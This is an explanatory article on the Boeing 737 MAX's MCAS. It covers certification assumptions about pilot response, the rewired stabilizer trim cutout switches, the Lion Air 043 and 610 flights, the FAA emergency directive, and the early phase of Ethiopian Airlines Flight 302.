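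Expecting a pilot to respond within three seconds was more realistic when the column cutout worked. Lemme argued in Satcom Guru that a pilot on earlier Boeing jets only had to pull the column to stop the trim. If the cutout switch tripped at half the column's travel, the other half was still available for recovery. The column's position therefore limited the mistrim, regardless of the trim's speed or the pilot's diagnosis.

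On the MAX, the pilot had to pull back on the column and also trim against MCAS with the thumb switches in the same few seconds. Boeing added the second action without evidence that pilots would perform it as quickly as the first. The Indonesian investigators found that the Lion Air crews did pull within two or three seconds, but the pull no longer stopped the trim, so the stabilizer kept moving. Pulling was the predictable response after decades of experience with the column cutout.

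Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated false commands during development and judged these no worse than a single one, on the assumption that crews would trim all the way back to neutral. The NTSB traced this assumption to the FAA's flight-test guide, in which pilots take "immediate action" to trim away a heavy control force, so the force never lasts long. Under that assumption, the cases in the first and third rows of the worked example can occur, but the case in the second cannot.

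### What the rules required

At certification, two US rules governed the failure. Rule 25.671 required that the airplane be capable of safe flight and landing after a single failure, and that a pilot be able to counteract probable malfunctions readily. Rule 25.672(b), which applied to automatic systems such as MCAS, required that a pilot be able to make an "initial counteraction" by switching the system off or, as the NTSB quotes the rule, "by overriding the failure by movement of the flight controls in the normal sense".

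Boeing could reasonably argue that MCAS met 25.672(b) for a single false command. Pulling the column when the nose drops is a movement in the normal sense, and Boeing calculated that the elevator could hold the airplane against a full 2.5-degree command. Lemme noted that Boeing had not confirmed this in flight at low altitude. A pilot could also switch MCAS off with the stabilizer trim cutout switches. The rule did not require that pulling the column stop the failed system, so Boeing could remove that protection without violating the rule's wording.

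The case for compliance was much weaker when MCAS issued a series of commands. A pilot who trimmed back only part of each one would eventually run out of elevator authority and could no longer override the failure with the column. The pilot could still deactivate MCAS, but the mistrim would remain, and 25.671 required a safe landing as well as an initial response. Compliance therefore depended on the pilot either trimming fully after every command or using the cutout switches early. Neither 25.671 nor 25.672(b) set a time limit for those actions. The times in Boeing's calculations came from guidance and from the separate out-of-trim rule.

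Boeing concluded in its safety analysis of the trim system that the changes met every applicable requirement, but outsiders cannot follow its argument in detail. In the redacted version, the pages describing the design and rating its hazards are blank, as is the column showing how Boeing complied with each rule. Most of what is known about the hazard assessment comes from investigators who had access to Boeing's records.

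### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing's simulator pilots faced a much simpler problem than a crew with a failed sensor would. To simulate a false MCAS command, Boeing moved the stabilizer at the rate and for the time that MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to assess their response to the movement, regardless of its cause.

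Besides moving the trim, a false angle-of-attack reading sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and triggers warnings that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagree. Boeing simulated none of these warnings in the MCAS tests, and the NTSB did not find them in the trim safety assessment it reviewed. When several warnings are active at once, a pilot has to decide which checklist to run first, and the stabilizer may be moving in the meantime. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for this.

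The Joint Authorities Technical Review reached the same conclusion from the certification records. Boeing's assumptions about how crews handle a false angle-of-attack reading came from earlier airplanes, where such a reading could not trigger MCAS, and Boeing had not formally validated them for the MAX. It had also relied on pilot action as the main protection before trying to design out the hazard, contrary to its own safe-design instructions.

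Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and it used them for every model it built. Lemme severely criticized the analysis but saw no concealment in it, describing the faulty reasoning as openly declared. The NTSB accordingly addressed its seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account all the warnings that might accompany a failure, and to require the same of manufacturers of other airliners. It also called for tested methods of predicting how pilots respond to failures, and for cockpit systems that show crews which action is most urgent. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt stressed that the board was examining the certification assumptions and had not analyzed the pilots' actions.

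## The cutout switches and thumb switches at certification

In Boeing's safety case, the last resort against a false MCAS command was the runaway stabilizer procedure, in which pilots stop the trim motor with the two stabilizer trim cutout switches. Boeing had rewired those switches for the MAX. On the NG, a pilot could cut off automatic trim alone and keep trimming with the thumb switches. On the MAX, stopping MCAS with the cutout switches also disables the thumb switches, so the pilot can trim only with the trim wheel.

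### How the wiring changed

The Seattle Times story *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit* (Baker and Gates, 2019) brought the change to wide attention. Boeing declined to explain to the reporters exactly what each switch did, so they worked it out from flight manuals. Peter Lemme had already raised the subject on his blog, and in August 2019 he traced the circuits in the same Satcom Guru analysis where he described the MCAS bypass.

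The NG's cutout switches were labeled MAIN ELEC and AUTOPILOT. In Lemme's reconstruction, signals from the thumb switches ran through MAIN ELEC, while commands from the flight control computers ran through AUTOPILOT. Moving AUTOPILOT to CUTOUT disconnected the computers' nose-up and nose-down commands, along with the signal that armed the motor for them, but left the thumb switches working.

On the MAX, the cutout switches are labeled PRI (primary) and B/U (backup). One 28-volt supply passes through both switches in series before it reaches the thumb switches and the relay that feeds the motor, so opening either switch cuts power to the motor. With both switches in their normal position, thumb trim and automatic trim work on both designs. The table gives the other three settings.

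| Switch at CUTOUT | NG thumb switches | NG automatic trim | MAX thumb switches | MAX automatic trim, including MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOPILOT (NG) or B/U (MAX) only | Work | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| MAIN ELEC (NG) or PRI (MAX) only | Stopped | Accounts differ | Stopped | Stopped |
| Both | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

It is unclear what the MAIN ELEC switch did by itself. Baker and Gates reported that it disabled the thumb switches. According to Seattle radio station KUOW's account of Lemme's argument, *Old 737 switch could have saved Ethiopian flight, engineer says*, it cut out the motor, which would have stopped automatic trim too. Lemme also described it that way in Satcom Guru in April 2019. The difference matters little for MCAS, because the AUTOPILOT switch would have isolated MCAS. MCAS sends its commands through the same connection as Speed Trim, and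 on the NG that connection ran through the AUTOPILOT switch.

The thumb switches were worth keeping because they had priority over automatic trim. When a MAX pilot presses them, a relay arms the motor for the pilot's command and signals the flight control computer to suppress its own trim command. Lemme found no computer signal that could block the pilot's arming signal. A pilot countering MCAS therefore had a powered control that MCAS could not override, but lost that control when switching MCAS off. Lemme argued that any system like MCAS should have its own off switch.

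### Boeing's reasons, and what pilots were told

Boeing told Baker and Gates that it had historically instructed pilots to move both switches when the stabilizer ran away, and that the new wiring matched the switches' function to that procedure. It had kept two switches for "commonality of the crew interface", so that the panel would be familiar to pilots of earlier models. Boeing did not answer a question about why the 737 originally had two switches.

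This explanation is plausible, since the separate functions dated from the 737s with two trim motors and the NG already had only one. It explains why Boeing thought it could drop the option with little loss, but not what the company gained by doing so. In May, Lemme called the change "change for change's sake." By August he attributed it partly to the design changes for the MCAS bypass and partly to reasons he could not identify.

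Wiring the switches in series lets either one stop the motor if the contacts in the other stick closed. A reader of Satcom Guru wondered whether Boeing had wanted this redundancy because MCAS could move the stabilizer so far, but doubted it. Boeing did not mention redundancy in its statement to the Seattle Times, and the redacted safety analysis the FAA released gives no reason for the change.

The FAA told pilots very little about the change. The agency's Flight Standardization Board, which assesses the training pilots need to move between models, listed the differences between the NG and the MAX. Its entry for these switches read "Stab Trim cutout switches panel nomenclature". Pilots could learn from this that the labels were new, but not that the switches could no longer isolate automatic trim. Lemme criticized the board for acknowledging the new switches without considering a runaway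 of automatic trim.

The new labels were also less informative. AUTOPILOT named the commands that the switch cut off, whereas PRI and B/U only rank two switches that do the same job. When a reader asked Lemme what the abbreviations meant, he could expand them but did not know what they referred to. The labeling rule in Boeing's compliance table, 25.1301, allows a label to give an item's "identification, function, or operating limitations", or a combination of these, so Boeing could argue that identifying the switch was enough.

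### Would the old switches have helped?

NG pilots did not train to use the AUTOPILOT switch alone, an option Boeing removed on the MAX. In the NG training manual, Boeing told them to make sure both switches were at CUTOUT before unfolding the trim wheel handles. A veteran 737 test pilot and Dennis Tajer, an American Airlines captain and union spokesman, told Baker and Gates that they could think of no procedure that used only one switch. Lemme agreed that none existed.

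Crews had a good reason to move both cutout switches. In a classic runaway, the motor keeps turning in one direction, and the crew has to remove all power to stop it. Pilots who see the trim wheel spinning cannot easily tell whether the fault lies in the motor, the thumb-switch circuit or the computer. Moving both switches works in every case, so the pilots don't have to identify the fault first.

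The old wiring alone would probably not have saved Lion Air 610. Its crew apparently did not know about MCAS and never reached the runaway stabilizer procedure. If they had followed the NG version of it as written, they would have disabled the thumb switches too.

Lemme said that if Boeing had kept the NG switches, it could have responded to the Lion Air crash by telling pilots to move the AUTOPILOT switch to CUTOUT and keep trimming with the thumb switches. In the second accident, the Ethiopian crew appears to have used the cutout switches and then been unable to turn the trim wheel. If the crew had still had electric trim, Lemme told the Seattle Times, "There's no doubt in my mind that they would have been fine."

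Doug Moss, an aviation consultant and former airline pilot, disagreed with giving crews that choice. He argued that a pilot pulling with 80 to 100 pounds of force is in no state to troubleshoot and needs a simple, instinctive action. The MAX wiring makes the action simpler because moving either switch stops the motor. On the NG, a pilot who hurriedly moved only the wrong switch might have left automatic trim running.

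Boeing could have met part of Moss's objection with a fixed sequence, in which pilots moved AUTOPILOT first and the other switch only if the trim continued. This sequence would take longer to stop a motor runaway. If a crew needed three extra seconds to see that the first switch had not worked, the stabilizer would move another 0.81 degrees at the MCAS rate. In an MCAS failure, the first switch would stop the trim and leave the crew with the thumb switches, instead of a wheel that they may not be able to move.

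Lemme's mechanism is sound, but he is too certain of the outcome. He has to assume that Boeing would have written the new instruction, that the crew would have followed it during several simultaneous warnings, and that they would then have trimmed for long enough. The last assumption is the easiest to accept. With MCAS disconnected, even short presses would have added up, because no new nose-down command would have undone them.

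The rewiring also made the order of the pilots' actions more important. In a 2021 airworthiness directive, EASA said the appropriate response to a false MCAS command was to trim nose-up until the airplane was back in trim and to use the cutout switches. If a MAX crew uses the cutout switches first, the stabilizer stays mistrimmed and the crew must correct it by hand. An NG-style AUTOPILOT switch would have let a crew stop the automatic trim at once and correct the mistrim afterward. Baker and Gates noted that Boeing's advice to relieve the loads with electric trim before using the cutout switches came at the bottom of the checklist.

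Lemme thought this should also have affected the safety assessment. He wrote in Satcom Guru that any hazard rating would distinguish a failure that leaves the crew with electric trim from one that leaves them with the hand crank, because the crank adds workload and can become very hard to turn.

### Where the thumb switches reach their limit

European regulators had separately accepted the trim wheel as a substitute for the thumb switches in part of the MAX's normal flight envelope. EASA's *CS 25.161 Trim* (2003) requires that a pilot be able to trim an airplane so that it stays in trim without further pressure on the controls or further adjustment. Simulation had shown that MAX pilots could not always do this with the thumb switches.

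EASA dealt with the problem in an equivalent-safety finding titled "Longitudinal trim at Vmo", which the UK CAA reprinted. Vmo and Mmo are the maximum operating limits, as an airspeed and as a Mach number. EASA gave two examples of conditions in which the thumb switches could not fully trim the airplane:

- "gear up/flaps up, aft center of gravity, near Vmo/Mmo corner"
- "gear down/flaps up, at speeds above 230 kts"

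With the flaps up, a travel-limit switch stops nose-down thumb trim well before the end of the stabilizer's range. An airplane generally needs more nose-down trim as it flies faster, and a center of gravity far aft increases that need because the tail then has to push down less to balance the airplane. A pilot who reaches this limit and needs more nose-down trim must turn the trim wheel or engage the autopilot.

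EASA's finding that the thumb switches lacked "authority" concerns a limit set by Boeing, at which the motor stops even if the load is light. The finding is not evidence that the MAX's motor would stall under a heavy load.

Boeing had limited thumb trim for safety, to reduce how far nose-down a pilot could leave the stabilizer before a dive, the situation that rule 25.255 covers. Boeing did not at first see a compliance problem, since the pilot could always trim by some means. After flight testing, FAA specialists questioned whether the design met the intent of the trim rule. EASA accepted the design because the rule does not specify a method of trimming and the limit made dives safer. It also considered it "unusual" to need the trim wheel, since this happened only in manual flight at the edges of the flight envelope.

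Some of the finding's wording seems to come from another airplane. According to its opening, "aisle stand trim switches" can trim the MAX throughout its flight envelope, but the 737 has no such switches. EASA's *Boeing 747-8 / -8F*, a similar finding for the 747-8, has almost the same passage, and the wording fits that airplane. A 747-8 pilot who runs out of thumb trim uses a second trim switch on the center console, while a MAX pilot has to unfold a handle and crank the trim wheel.

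The finding bears on the accidents less directly than early coverage suggested. Reuters, in a story carried by SABC News, described the conditions as speeds above 230 knots with the flaps retracted, and compared them with those of the two crashes. But EASA gave the 230-knot figure for flight with the landing gear down, and an airliner climbing away from an airport normally has its gear up. More importantly, Lemme's circuit trace shows that the flaps-up limit interrupts only nose-down commands. A pilot recovering from MCAS needs to trim nose-up, which the limit does not prevent.

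The finding exposes an inconsistency in Boeing's protection against nose-down mistrim. Boeing restricted the pilots' thumb switches to make an out-of-trim dive safer, yet MCAS used the automatic trim path, which could drive the stabilizer much further nose-down. Lemme found that Boeing had left this arrangement unchanged on the MAX. EASA did not mention MCAS in the finding. An agency spokesperson told Reuters that EASA had issued the finding in February 2016, a month before Boeing raised the MCAS limit to 2.5 degrees.

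EASA had also relied on procedures and training that would "clearly explain" when pilots might need the wheel. The spokesperson told Reuters this meant Boeing's flight crew operations manual. Reuters checked a 1,400-page American Airlines manual for the MAX from October 2017. It explained that the thumb switches had less range than the wheel but did not list the conditions in which a pilot might need the wheel. A source at Lion Air said the airline's training materials had not covered this either, and that Boeing advised the airline about it only after the crash.

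## The two Lion Air flights and the emergency directive, October and November 2018

Lion Air flew the same 737 MAX with the same faulty sensor on two consecutive flights. The crew of Flight 043 stopped MCAS with the cutout switches and landed in Jakarta late on October 28, 2018. Another crew flew the airplane the next morning as Flight 610. The captain countered MCAS with the thumb switches for more than five minutes, but the airplane crashed a minute after he handed control to the first officer.

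An engineer in Denpasar, Bali, had replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor a few hours before Flight 043. According to KNKT, the replacement read about 21 degrees too high. The installation test should have exposed an error of that size. The engineer said the sensor had passed, but the photographs offered as proof came from a different airplane, and the investigators could not confirm the result.

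### Flight 043: cutout and manual trim

Besides the captain and first officer, Flight 043 had a third pilot in the cockpit, a first officer qualified on the MAX who was traveling in the jump seat (a spare seat behind the crew). The captain already had the sensor in mind because he had discussed the repair with the engineer and mentioned it in his briefing.

The stick shaker started just after liftoff and ran for about 96 minutes, until landing. At about 400 feet, the captain saw a warning that the two airspeed readings disagreed. He gave control to the first officer, compared both pilots' displays with the standby instruments and found that his own was wrong.

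MCAS began trimming after the flaps retracted and the autopilot disengaged. The captain was looking down for a checklist when the third pilot warned him that the airplane was diving. The first officer said the column was heavy, and the captain told him to trim. After three automatic trim commands, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back. The captain noticed that the stabilizer moved nose-down a few seconds after the first officer released the thumb switches. He had no manual that described MCAS, but he judged this to be a runaway stabilizer and moved the stabilizer trim switches to CUTOUT.

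The captain switched off the trim motor about eight minutes after takeoff. He had made an urgency call to air traffic control 2 minutes and 22 seconds earlier, and according to KNKT, the first officer had already complained of a heavy column by then. The four seconds in Boeing's calculations covered only a pilot's first response to the trim. This crew apparently needed at least 35 times as long to work out what was wrong and switch off the motor.

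A few minutes later, the captain moved the switches back to NORMAL. The nose-down trimming resumed almost immediately, so he returned the switches to CUTOUT, and the crew used the trim wheel until landing.

KNKT does not explain why the wheel was usable, and its account of the flight does not include the airspeed or stabilizer position at cutout. There are some clues in the flight recorder data. The airplane was climbing through about 10,000 feet, so the elevator still had enough authority to raise the nose. The first officer had been trimming against MCAS, and the cutout switches blocked the last MCAS command before it moved the stabilizer.

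Restoring the power probably helped too. While the motor was running again, near 17,000 feet, the crew made several more inputs with the thumb switches, and the stabilizer responded. The recorder shows the crew trimming with the wheel from about six minutes after the first cutout. By then they had had two chances to remove mistrim electrically. Flight 043 is good evidence that a crew could make ordinary trim changes with the wheel for more than an hour, but it provides little evidence about whether a pilot could crank out a large mistrim at high speed.

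The next crew received little of this information. In the maintenance log, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for the elevator feel system. He left out the stick shaker, the runaway stabilizer and the cutout switches. The crew moved the switches back to NORMAL after landing. The captain also wrote in an online safety report that Speed Trim had run in the wrong direction. Lion Air's safety department acknowledged that report about two hours after Flight 610 crashed.

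### Flight 610: 26 commands in six and a half minutes

On Flight 610, the stick shaker started as the nose lifted off the runway, and the airspeed and altitude warnings followed within a minute. When the crew first retracted the flaps, about two minutes after takeoff, automatic trim ran nose-down for ten seconds and moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again and trimmed nose-up for five seconds, but the airplane lost about 600 feet.

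Extending the flaps disabled MCAS for more than two and a half minutes, although the pilots could not have known this. The crew then retracted the flaps, and the cockpit voice recorder picked up no discussion of why. In the remaining six and a half minutes of the recording, KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the thumb switches.

The captain was flying during 21 of the 26 MCAS commands, and he interrupted most of them with inputs lasting one to nine seconds. The entries in KNKT's timeline add up to roughly 95 seconds of MCAS trim while he was flying and roughly 120 seconds of his own nose-up trim. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second and he moved it back at 0.2, so he reversed about 24 of 26 degrees of nose-down movement, which is more than the stabilizer's entire range. His inputs usually brought the stabilizer back above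 5 units, and while he kept it there he could control the airplane's altitude.

The thumb switches could counter MCAS but could not stop it from activating again, so the captain had to keep using them while air traffic control gave the crew eight headings to fly. The first officer was answering the radio and reading the unreliable airspeed checklist, which had taken him more than a minute to find.

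About ten minutes after takeoff, the captain asked the first officer to take over. The first officer trimmed for three seconds, which brought the stabilizer to 5.4 units, and said that he had control. The table covers the remaining minute.

| Time after he took control | MCAS command | His nose-up trim afterward | Stabilizer position | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 8 seconds | 1 second | From 5.4 to 3.4 units, then 3.5 | – |
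| 21 seconds | 3 seconds | 1 second, then 4 seconds | 2.9 units, then 3.4 | 65 pounds |
| 33 seconds | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 pounds |
| 49 seconds | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 pounds |
| 59 seconds | Until the recording ended | None | Near zero | – |

After the first command in the table, each new MCAS command began about five seconds after the first officer released the switches. His one-second input recovered only 0.1 unit but still reset MCAS. Brief trimming left him worse off than not trimming, because the stabilizer would have stayed at about 3.4 units if he had left the switches alone. He needed to hold the switches for about ten seconds to undo the first command.

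The four-second input in the table shows that the switches could still move the stabilizer while the first officer was pulling with 65 pounds of force. The next input is weaker evidence, because the timeline gives the stabilizer position as 1.3 units both before and after it. The overspeed warning sounded a few seconds later.

The pull on the column eventually reached 103 pounds, and the airplane kept descending. For the maneuvers it covers, certification rule 25.143, which KNKT reprints, allows a short-term pull of up to 75 pounds with two hands on the wheel or 50 with one. The first officer had passed the two-handed limit by the third command.

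KNKT attributed the first officer's short trim inputs partly to his training and experience. His records noted repeated difficulty with manual handling. He also had much less time than the captain to learn what the airplane was doing. The captain had been through the first ten-second command and then practiced his response 21 times, while the first officer spent most of those minutes on the checklist. The captain said nothing about the trimming when he handed over control, and KNKT could not determine why. He may not have realized how much he was trimming, may have been too busy to mention it, or may have assumed that the first officer would see the need.

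### Why one crew coped

In November 2018, Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator, told Fortune (2018) that he wanted to know why one crew had coped with the false warnings and trim and the next had not. Part of the answer is how the crews divided the work. On both flights, a first officer was flying when the column became too heavy. On Flight 043, the captain was free to watch the trim while a third pilot watched the flight path. On Flight 610, the captain had been flying while the first officer read, so neither could easily look for a pattern.

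The captain of Flight 610 had a flight attendant call for an engineer who was traveling on board but was not qualified on the MAX. The voice recorder picked up what sounded like the cockpit door opening, and the captain then asked someone to look at what was happening.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2018), numbered 2018-23-51, ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the MAX flight manual within three days. It left the design of MCAS unchanged and relied on the existing runaway stabilizer procedure, although the agency called this an interim action and left open the possibility of further rules. The directive does not mention either Lion Air flight. Its approach was reasonable only if an average crew could recognize a false MCAS command and stop it in time.

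Flight 043 was the obvious evidence for that assumption. Its crew did not know about MCAS and still found the right switches, so a crew that had read the directive should have done at least as well. A simulator session in early December, with FAA participation, also supported it. In that session, crews who kept countering MCAS with the thumb switches could control the airplane, and the runaway stabilizer procedure solved the problem.

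This is weak support. Even if the two Lion Air crews were a random sample of MAX crews, one success in two attempts would fit, at 95 percent confidence, a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent. The crew of Flight 043 was also not typical, because it had a third pilot and a captain who knew about the new sensor. It still took minutes to find the solution, then briefly undid it. The simulator crews knew what kind of failure to expect and had instructions to complete the relevant checklists.

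The simulator team also recreated Flight 610. When pilots used the thumb switches only briefly, the mistrim built up until they could no longer hold altitude by pulling the column. The pilots found the air traffic control calls distracting and the checklist for unreliable airspeed hard to finish. Together, the simulator runs suggest that the procedure worked for a crew that reached it, though how many crews would reach it remained unknown.

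### The cues in the directive

Boeing had published its own bulletin on November 6, the day before the directive. According to the copy for the Brazilian airline Gol, *Uncommanded Nose Down Stabilizer Trim Due to Erroneous Angle of Attack* (2018), Boeing issued the bulletin to emphasize the runaway stabilizer checklist. The company likewise said in a statement to The Air Current that it was directing operators to existing procedures. A PPRuNe forum post, *Boeing Bulletin*, reproduces much of the bulletin's wording.

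The directive required crews to follow the procedure if the stabilizer moved without a command and any of nine other signs was present. Boeing's bulletin listed the same signs. The table compares these signs with what happened on the two Lion Air flights.

| Sign listed in the directive | Flight 043 | Flight 610 |
|---|---|---|
| Stick shaker, on the affected side only | From liftoff to landing | From liftoff, with one brief pause |
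| Minimum speed bar, on the affected side only | Merged with the maximum speed bar | Merged with the maximum speed bar |
| Increasing nose-down control forces | "Too heavy to hold back" | Up to 103 pounds |
| Airspeed disagreement alert | At about 400 feet | Within ten seconds of liftoff |
| Altitude disagreement alert | Yes | Within a minute of liftoff |
| Angle-of-attack disagreement alert, if installed | Not available | Not available |
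| Elevator feel pressure light | Yes | Called out before MCAS activated |
| Autopilot may disengage | After about a minute | Never engaged |
| Autopilot will not engage | Disengaged at once on the second attempt | Never engaged |

The list accurately describes the signs of a false angle-of-attack reading, but most of them are poor indicators of a trim problem. On Flight 610, the stick shaker, the two disagreement alerts and the feel pressure light all came before the first MCAS command. They pointed to the unreliable airspeed checklist, and the captain asked for its memorized steps less than a minute after takeoff. To choose the runaway stabilizer procedure instead, pilots still had to notice that the stabilizer was moving.

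The stick shaker was also harder to interpret than the directive implies. A false reading on the left side activates only the captain's shaker, but a mechanical link joins the two columns, and KNKT notes that both pilots can feel the vibration from either shaker.

Most of the fleet lacked the alert that identified the actual fault. Boeing had intended the alert to appear on every MAX when the two angle-of-attack readings differed by 10 degrees or more for ten seconds. By mistake, the display software activated it only on airplanes with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about 20 percent of airlines, not including Lion Air, had bought. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing still considered the error no safety issue but brought the correction forward.

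### The order of steps

The runaway stabilizer procedure in the MAX flight manual, which the FAA reproduced in the directive, was short:

1. Disengage the autopilot and control the airplane's pitch with the column and the thumb switches.
2. If relaxing the column causes the trim to move, set the stabilizer trim cutout switches to CUTOUT.
3. If the runaway continues, hold the trim wheel against rotation and trim the airplane by hand.

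The test in step 2 relies on the column cutout, which stops a nose-down runaway only while the pilot is pulling. Because MCAS bypassed the cutout, the stabilizer could move even while the pilot pulled. The movement also stopped and restarted depending on when the pilot used the thumb switches, regardless of the column's position. A pilot who applied step 2 literally could have concluded that this was not a runaway stabilizer.

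The FAA left the three steps unchanged and addressed the difference in a note. The note describes MCAS without naming it and warns that a false angle-of-attack reading can cause nose-down trim for up to ten seconds at a time. If that happens along with any of the listed signs, the crew must follow the procedure, set the switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

The requirement to leave the switches at CUTOUT would have prevented the captain of Flight 043 from restarting MCAS, but his crew would also have lost the electric trim they used before the second cutout. Under the directive, a crew that cut the power while the airplane was still badly out of trim had no approved way to restore electric trim through the thumb switches.

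It therefore mattered a great deal whether pilots used the thumb switches before the cutout switches. Step 1 mentions electric trim only "as required". Clearer advice comes near the end of the note, after the list of signs, where the FAA warned that pilots might at first need more force on the column and added that electric trim "can be used to neutralize control column pitch forces" before cutout. This wording makes trimming before cutout optional. The directive does not explain that moving the cutout switches disables the thumb switches, or tell pilots to delay the cutout until the column feels light.

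Boeing, as quoted in the *Boeing Bulletin* post, warned pilots that the nose-down trim might restart five seconds after they released the thumb switches. The cycles would continue until the crew used both cutout switches, and the stabilizer could reach its nose-down limit unless the crew both used those switches and countered the trim "completely". This description fits the final minute of Flight 610 well. The FAA left both the five-second restart and the need for complete correction out of the text it made mandatory.

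Neither the directive nor the quoted bulletin text mentions the flaps, although the captain of Flight 610 had unknowingly disabled MCAS by extending them. In the December simulator session, crews with a false angle-of-attack reading kept the flaps at their takeoff setting and returned to land without significant trouble. Flaps have speed limits, so this would not have helped every crew, but a crew that got the warnings immediately after takeoff could have prevented MCAS from activating by leaving them extended.

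### Airspeed and the trim wheel

The directive has no advice on airspeed or thrust. A crew with a false angle-of-attack reading would probably also be working through the unreliable airspeed checklist, and the FAA did not say which procedure to do first. With the flaps up, that checklist called for a pitch of 4 degrees nose-up and 75 percent engine fan speed. KNKT reprints a training manual passage which explains that these settings are "biased toward a higher airspeed", because flying too fast is safer than flying too slowly when the true speed is uncertain.

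That is sensible protection against a stall, but it makes trimming by hand harder, because the load on the wheel rises with the square of the airspeed. A pilot could follow both procedures correctly and start trimming by hand while the airplane was accelerating. Telling crews to control their speed before using the cutout switches would have addressed this conflict.

The FAA said only one thing about the trim wheel, that pilots could use manual trim before and after moving the switches to CUTOUT. This statement was in the last sentence of the procedure, which the Federal Register accidentally cut off when it first printed the rule on December 6. It later republished the FAA (2018) document in full. The complete sentence includes no warning that the wheel might be hard to turn, and the directive omits Boeing's existing advice on relieving the air loads before turning it.

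## Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 and the dispute over its crew's actions, 2019 to 2023

On March 10, 2019, four months after the FAA issued its emergency directive, a false angle-of-attack reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crew cut power to the trim motor 38 seconds after the first MCAS command began, much sooner than the crew of Lion Air 043 had. But the airplane was still badly out of trim, and the first officer could not turn the trim wheel. About two and a half minutes later the crew restored power, and the airplane crashed roughly half a minute later.

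Ethiopian, American and French investigators agree on most of this sequence but disagree about whether the crew could have recovered, and so about what caused the crash.

The captain was 29 and flew the airplane throughout. He had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX, and his training records were generally above average, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in total.

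The table gives the main events in Coordinated Universal Time, with airspeeds from the undamaged right-hand system. It omits thrust, which hardly changed. According to the EAIB's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019), the engines ran at about 94 percent fan speed, the takeoff setting, for most of the flight, and the throttles did not move.

| Time | Event | Airspeed (knots) | Stabilizer (units) | Pull on the column (pounds) |
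|---|---|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | Left angle-of-attack reading fails | About 170 | 5.6 | Light |
| 05:40:00 | First MCAS command, 9 seconds | 267 | From 4.6 to 2.1 | About 90 |
| 05:40:14 | Thumb switches nose-up, 2 seconds | – | From 2.1 to 2.3 | – |
| 05:40:22 | Second MCAS command, 7 seconds | – | From 2.3 to 0.4 | – |
| 05:40:28 | Thumb switches nose-up, 9 seconds | – | From 0.4 to 2.3 | – |
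| 05:40:38 | Switches to CUTOUT | 332 | 2.3 | 80 |
| 05:40:43 | Third MCAS command, motor unpowered | – | 2.3 | – |
| 05:41:49 | First officer tries the trim wheel | 340 to 375 | 2.3 | 80 to 110 |
| 05:43:11 | Power restored; two nose-up thumb inputs of about 1 second | 367 | From 2.1 to 2.3 | About 100 |
| 05:43:21 | Fourth MCAS command, 5 seconds | – | From 2.3 to 1.0 | 100, falling to 78 |
| 05:43:44 | Recording ends | 500 | About 1 | – |

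Most of these figures are from the EAIB's final report of December 2022. The low point of 0.4 units and the position of 2.1 units just before the last thumb inputs are from the preliminary report. The final report gives the second figure as 2.3 units.

### Takeoff with a false reading

About ten seconds after the captain raised the nose for takeoff, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor read about 15. The stick shaker started. The captain's display showed falsely low airspeed and altitude, and a red and black band marked his speed as dangerously slow. The first officer's display remained correct.

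The crew still had good control of the airplane. The captain kept it in trim with the thumb switches, and MCAS could not activate because the flaps were extended. According to the EAIB's analysis, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the average pull on the control column was only 25 percent higher than on earlier takeoffs. The increase came from the elevator feel shift, which had responded to the same false reading.

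The captain lowered the nose a little and tried to engage the autopilot. It disconnected twice, then engaged on the third attempt at about 1,000 feet. The false reading had produced a minimum speed above 340 knots, so the autopilot pitched down to accelerate and trimmed the stabilizer from 5.6 to 4.6 units. It disconnected after 32 seconds with the airplane descending at 1,400 feet per minute.

The captain had meanwhile called for the flaps to be raised, which removed the last condition preventing MCAS from activating. If the crew had left the flaps at 5 degrees and stayed within the flap speed limit, MCAS would not have issued any of its four commands. The EAIB noted that the FAA had left the role of the flaps out of the directive.

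At about the same moment, the autothrottle should have reduced the engines from takeoff to climb thrust. It did not, because the flight management computer had detected that the two airspeeds disagreed and stopped sending valid thrust commands. The autothrottle stayed in a standby mode called ARM, and the only sign was a display label that did not change. The pilots could still have moved the thrust levers by hand.

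### From the first MCAS command to cutout

MCAS first activated at 05:40:00, as the flaps finished retracting, and moved the stabilizer 2.5 units nose-down in nine seconds. The captain pulled back on the column, with about 90 pounds of force by the end, and kept the airplane almost level. His pull could not stop the trim motor because MCAS bypassed the column cutout. Using the thumb switches, using the cutout switches or holding the trim wheel would each have stopped the motor.

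The captain first pressed the thumb switches five seconds after the command ended. He held them for two seconds and recovered only 0.2 units. The EAIB suggested that he held them so briefly out of muscle memory, since pilots normally trim for two or three seconds at a time.

The second MCAS command began five seconds after the captain stopped trimming. He said "cut it", but then gave priority to trimming and told the first officer to trim with him. This time the nose-up input lasted nine seconds and ended the MCAS command about two seconds early. It recovered 1.9 units at 0.21 degrees per second, which matches the best rate on Lion Air 610. The trim motor was therefore working normally while the captain pulled hard on the column at more than 300 knots.

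The crew's long trim input reversed the second MCAS command but returned the stabilizer only to 2.3 units, its position before that command. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, pointed out that the crew never trimmed out the first command.

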